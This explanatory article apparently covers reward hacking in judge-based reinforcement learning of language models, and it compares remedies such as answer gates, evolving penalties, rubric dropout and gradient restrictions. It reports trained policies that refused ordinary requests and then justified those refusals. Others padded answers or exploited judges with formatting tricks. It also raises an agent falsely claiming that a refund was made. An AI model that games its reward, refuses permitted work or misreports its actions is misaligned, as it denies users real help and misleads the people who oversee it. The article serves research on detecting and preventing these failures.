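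Suppose the question is "Touching the live wire in a cracked lamp causes ___", and the answer is "electric shock". One attempt explains current and insulation in polished prose, passes nine of ten checklist items, and answers "a short circuit". Another consists of two clumsy sentences, passes three items, and answers "electric shock":

| Attempt | Format | Answer | Checklist | Reward without gate | Reward with gate |
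|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and wrong | 0.75 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| Plain and right | 0.75 | 6 | 0.3 | 7.05 | 7.05 |

A right answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one with or without the gate, because the checklist is worth at most 1 point. The gate matters more when every attempt is wrong. Suppose four attempts fail, but a polished one passes nine checklist items and the others pass three each. Without the gate, their rewards are 1.65, 1.05, 1.05 and 1.05. K2V's training algorithm divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences. The polished attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single right answer would get if the other three attempts earned equal rewards. With the gate, all four rewards are 0.75, so the group provides no training signal.

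Yuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | Agriculture | Law | Medicine | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and gated checklist | 62.8 | 43.3 | 78.5 | 84.2 |
| Answer and ungated checklist | 53.4 | 35.1 | 72.2 | 59.0 |
| Answer only | 61.6 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 72.9 |
| Checklist only | 43.5 | 36.9 | 66.9 | 46.9 |

On these four tests, adding the judge without a gate gave worse results than leaving the judge out, though it helped on a harder mathematics test. The ungated policy wrote longer and longer answers, which passed more checklist items. Training on the checklist alone stopped after about 500 steps because the answers no longer fit in memory.

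Preparing the questions and checklists took about 282 hours on one H100 graphics processor with a 72-billion-parameter model. Replacing that model with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the three subject scores by less than 2 points. The gate still gives most of the reward to a right answer with bad reasoning, and the researchers tested it only on question answering with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

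*OpenReward* (2025) describes a gate used to train a judge model that looks up evidence with tools before rating long answers. The judge earned a reward for its tool use only if its final verdict was correct. Without the gate, it searched too much, and when rewarded only for its verdict, it searched too little. In the lamp shop example, the state check would be the gate.

### Penalties for new exploits

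A gate needs a correct answer, which a counselling session or a short story doesn't have. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead look for exploits as they appear. Their main reward comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for recurring flaws that the reward model scores highly, and can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller judge checks every answer against the whole list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 points. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

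They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps. The counselling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100:

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties reduced the decline and raised the best score, whereas early stopping can't raise the best score. Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic". The model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmarks, but two other judges found similar or larger gains in counselling.

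Retraining the reward model on the discovered exploits worked less well. The researchers added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000, and the policy then found mostly different exploits. Counselling scores also fell when the policy trained on longer conversations with a simulated patient, and the penalties again helped. This test was the closest to a customer service dialogue, but it involved no tools.

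The method can respond only to habits that are already visible, and it needs a judge to check every answer. It also depends on the proposing model's preferences. One penalty applied to observations that opened with a disclaimer such as "tell me if this misses the mark". Such disclaimers may be padding in counselling, but a similar rule could discourage the justified "I can't tell" in the answer about the cracked lamp, as K2's rubrics might have done.

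Some penalties for tool use don't need a judge. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang and colleagues use programs that detect repeated and empty commands and give each tool call a score of −1 or 0. Since the score is never positive, an agent can't earn anything by making more calls.

### Changing the rubric during training

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric during training. After each training step, a language model examines the policy's answers for signs of reward hacking and for rubric items that may have encouraged it. Another model summarises these findings and compares them with records from earlier steps, including past rubric changes. This second model can then add, reword, delete, merge or split items, or change their weights. If the policy has mastered an item, the system can replace it with a harder one.

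The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under four conditions to find out where the benefit came from:

| Rubric | Science | Medicine | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Revised without access to earlier records | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final rubric from a full run, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Revised throughout with access to earlier records | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

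Most of the gain came from the better final rubric. Changing the rubric during training added at most 0.4 points on these tests, which is less than the variation between repeated evaluations of one model. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from reduced reward hacking.

The system uses about 2.7 million tokens per step, or roughly a billion over a 400-step run. Training took about 5% longer when the revisions ran in the background and 92% longer when it had to wait for them. A developer could spread this computation over several runs by reusing the final rubric, although training a different policy may expose different weaknesses in it. The tests covered science, medicine, instruction following and writing, but not tool use.

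Rubric dropout is much cheaper. Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies one item doesn't earn a reward every time. All answers to the same prompt face the same items, which keeps their rewards comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one pass, so the method needs no extra calls. These are the scores that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, gave the 8-billion-parameter model:

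| Subject and rubric | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. It works less well when a rubric has redundant items. If two items check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Dropping similar items together improved the results further. Moonshot's use of several alternative rubrics for K2.5 may help for a similar reason, since a trick has to work under all of them.

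### Limiting how the policy changes

A developer can also leave the reward alone and restrict what the policy learns from it. The usual method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = expected reward − *β* · KL(policy, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a larger *β* keeps the policy closer to the starting model. The idea is that a judge is most reliable on the kind of answers that model writes.

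K2's objective pulls the policy less strongly towards the starting model, because it compares each new policy with the one just before the update. In the idealised form given earlier, each update multiplies an answer's probability by exp(*r*/*τ*), apart from a normalising factor. With the same rewards, *n* updates together multiply it by exp(*n* · *r*/*τ*), the same as one update with the constant *τ*/*n*. After 100 updates, the pull towards the starting model is a hundredth as strong.

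Experiments have produced different results on how much the standard penalty helps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a chat model with a judge that gave scores without reasoning first. The policy hacked the judge at every value of *β* they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a large benefit on school mathematics. Without a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% as it learned to confuse the judge with brackets and formatting tags. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. Their judge could see the correct answers, which may have made genuine solutions a more dependable source of reward than in open-ended chat.

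The distance penalty limits how far the policy moves, but some exploits need only a small change, such as a new opening phrase, while useful learning may need a large one. Ackermann and colleagues therefore penalise the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the expected reward responds to small changes in the policy. They argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks, where a slightly different answer would lose the reward. Their method raised accuracy on the same problems to 67.8%. In chat, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, compared with 52.8% with the distance penalty.

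In one experiment, computing the penalty lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. But the method does not protect against a judge that is wrong about a whole range of similar answers, because the mistaken reward is flat across that range. A consistent preference for confident answers might be an example.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of learning. They had noticed that the main direction in which a model's parameters changed stayed fairly constant in clean training but shifted more when the model was hacking its reward. Their method has three steps:

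1. Train the model briefly on clean examples and record how each matrix of parameters changes.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the change.
3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies along these directions, and give more weight to the directions that mattered most in step 1.

They tested this on mathematics problems with a planted loophole, using a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole:

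| Method | Best | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions | 0.52–0.54 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.51–0.53 |

All the runs also had a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this penalty did not prevent the collapse. The gradient penalty that worked for Ackermann and colleagues only delayed the collapse here.

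With one trusted direction, the policy did not fully exploit the loophole within 400 steps, while with five or ten it did so after about 200. But fewer directions leave less room for learning skills that the clean examples didn't use. The study is preliminary and covers one small model, one kind of task and one loophole. An agent that has to learn when to question a customer may need to change in more ways than a model that practises mathematics.

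### Stopping early and checking from outside

If quality rises before it falls, a developer can keep the version of the model from the peak. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, the best score with the full rubric was 67.5, while the late average with dropout was 57.4. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than letting the run continue with dropout, though luck always slightly inflates a best score.

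The training judge's scores can't reveal that moment, because they keep rising. A judge from another model family may reveal it, but can be expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the outside judge that Yang and colleagues used, costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, their training judge. They could therefore afford it only for occasional tests on questions from a different source, not for every training answer. The signal from the policy's own probabilities, described in the previous section, can also locate the peak, but it can't reveal flaws in the rubric. Neither can an outside judge that grades by the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues discovered that their medical answers had got worse only when the panel also judged them without the rubric.

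An outside judge can be fooled by the same answers as the training judge. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge to reason like GPT-OSS-120B, then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B. When they read over 100 of the Llama model's answers, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and then arguing that the refusal was correct. Its scores had risen with both judges, so checking against the larger one did not reveal the problem. The model also won about 90% of comparisons in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Adding warnings to the judge's prompt did not solve the problem.

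GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so a judge from a third company might have noticed what they missed. Even so, a high score from a model that took no part in training is weak evidence of quality by itself. The human votes for K2 are therefore better evidence than its Arena-Hard score.

The number of answers that people need to read depends on how common the exploit is. If it appears in a share *q* of answers, a random sample of *n* contains at least one example with probability

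1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If an exploit appears in 2% of answers, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one case, and a sample of 20 has a 33% chance. Readers have to compare many answers to notice habits such as opening with "Okay", which look harmless in a single reply. For tool use, they also need to see the calls and results, because otherwise a false claim that a refund was made will look like good service.

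Developers can test an audit before relying on it. Wang and colleagues planted known preferences in a judge and used the resulting answers to develop an automatic detector of reward hacking. Developers could use the same approach to test whether human readers notice a planted exploit, and how soon.

### Where ground truth is available

The remedies differ in how much trusted information they need:

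| Remedy | Trusted information | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer gate | A correct answer for each task | Factual questions, and training a judge that uses tools |
| Evolving penalties | None beyond the original preference data | Counselling and stories |
| Revised rubric | None, though correct answers can help | Written answers |
| Rubric dropout | None | Medical and scientific answers |
| Distance or gradient penalty | None | Chat and mathematics, and summaries for the distance penalty |
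| Trusted directions | Clean training examples | Mathematics |
| Outside judge | Evidence that it agrees with people | Written answers |
| Human samples | People who can recognise good work | Written answers |

Developers most need a judge for tasks with little ground truth, such as writing stories. A gate could check a story's length or whether it includes a required fact, but that would not make the judge's opinion of the prose more reliable. Moonshot's method of updating K2's critic on verifiable tasks has the same weakness. Rentschler and Roberts nearly stabilised training with correct answers to only 1% of the problems, but the closest equivalent for stories would be a steady supply of human ratings, which cost more to collect and can conflict.

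Tool use is an easier case because many tasks leave a record that a program can check. A developer can gate the judge's score, counting it only when the record passes the check, and can also use the record to test the judge. In the WEFT project, Mao and colleagues compared judges with verifiers before training. Repeating the comparison during training could show whether the judge was becoming too lenient. However, none of the studies above trained a customer service agent with a gated judge and measured whether it served people better.
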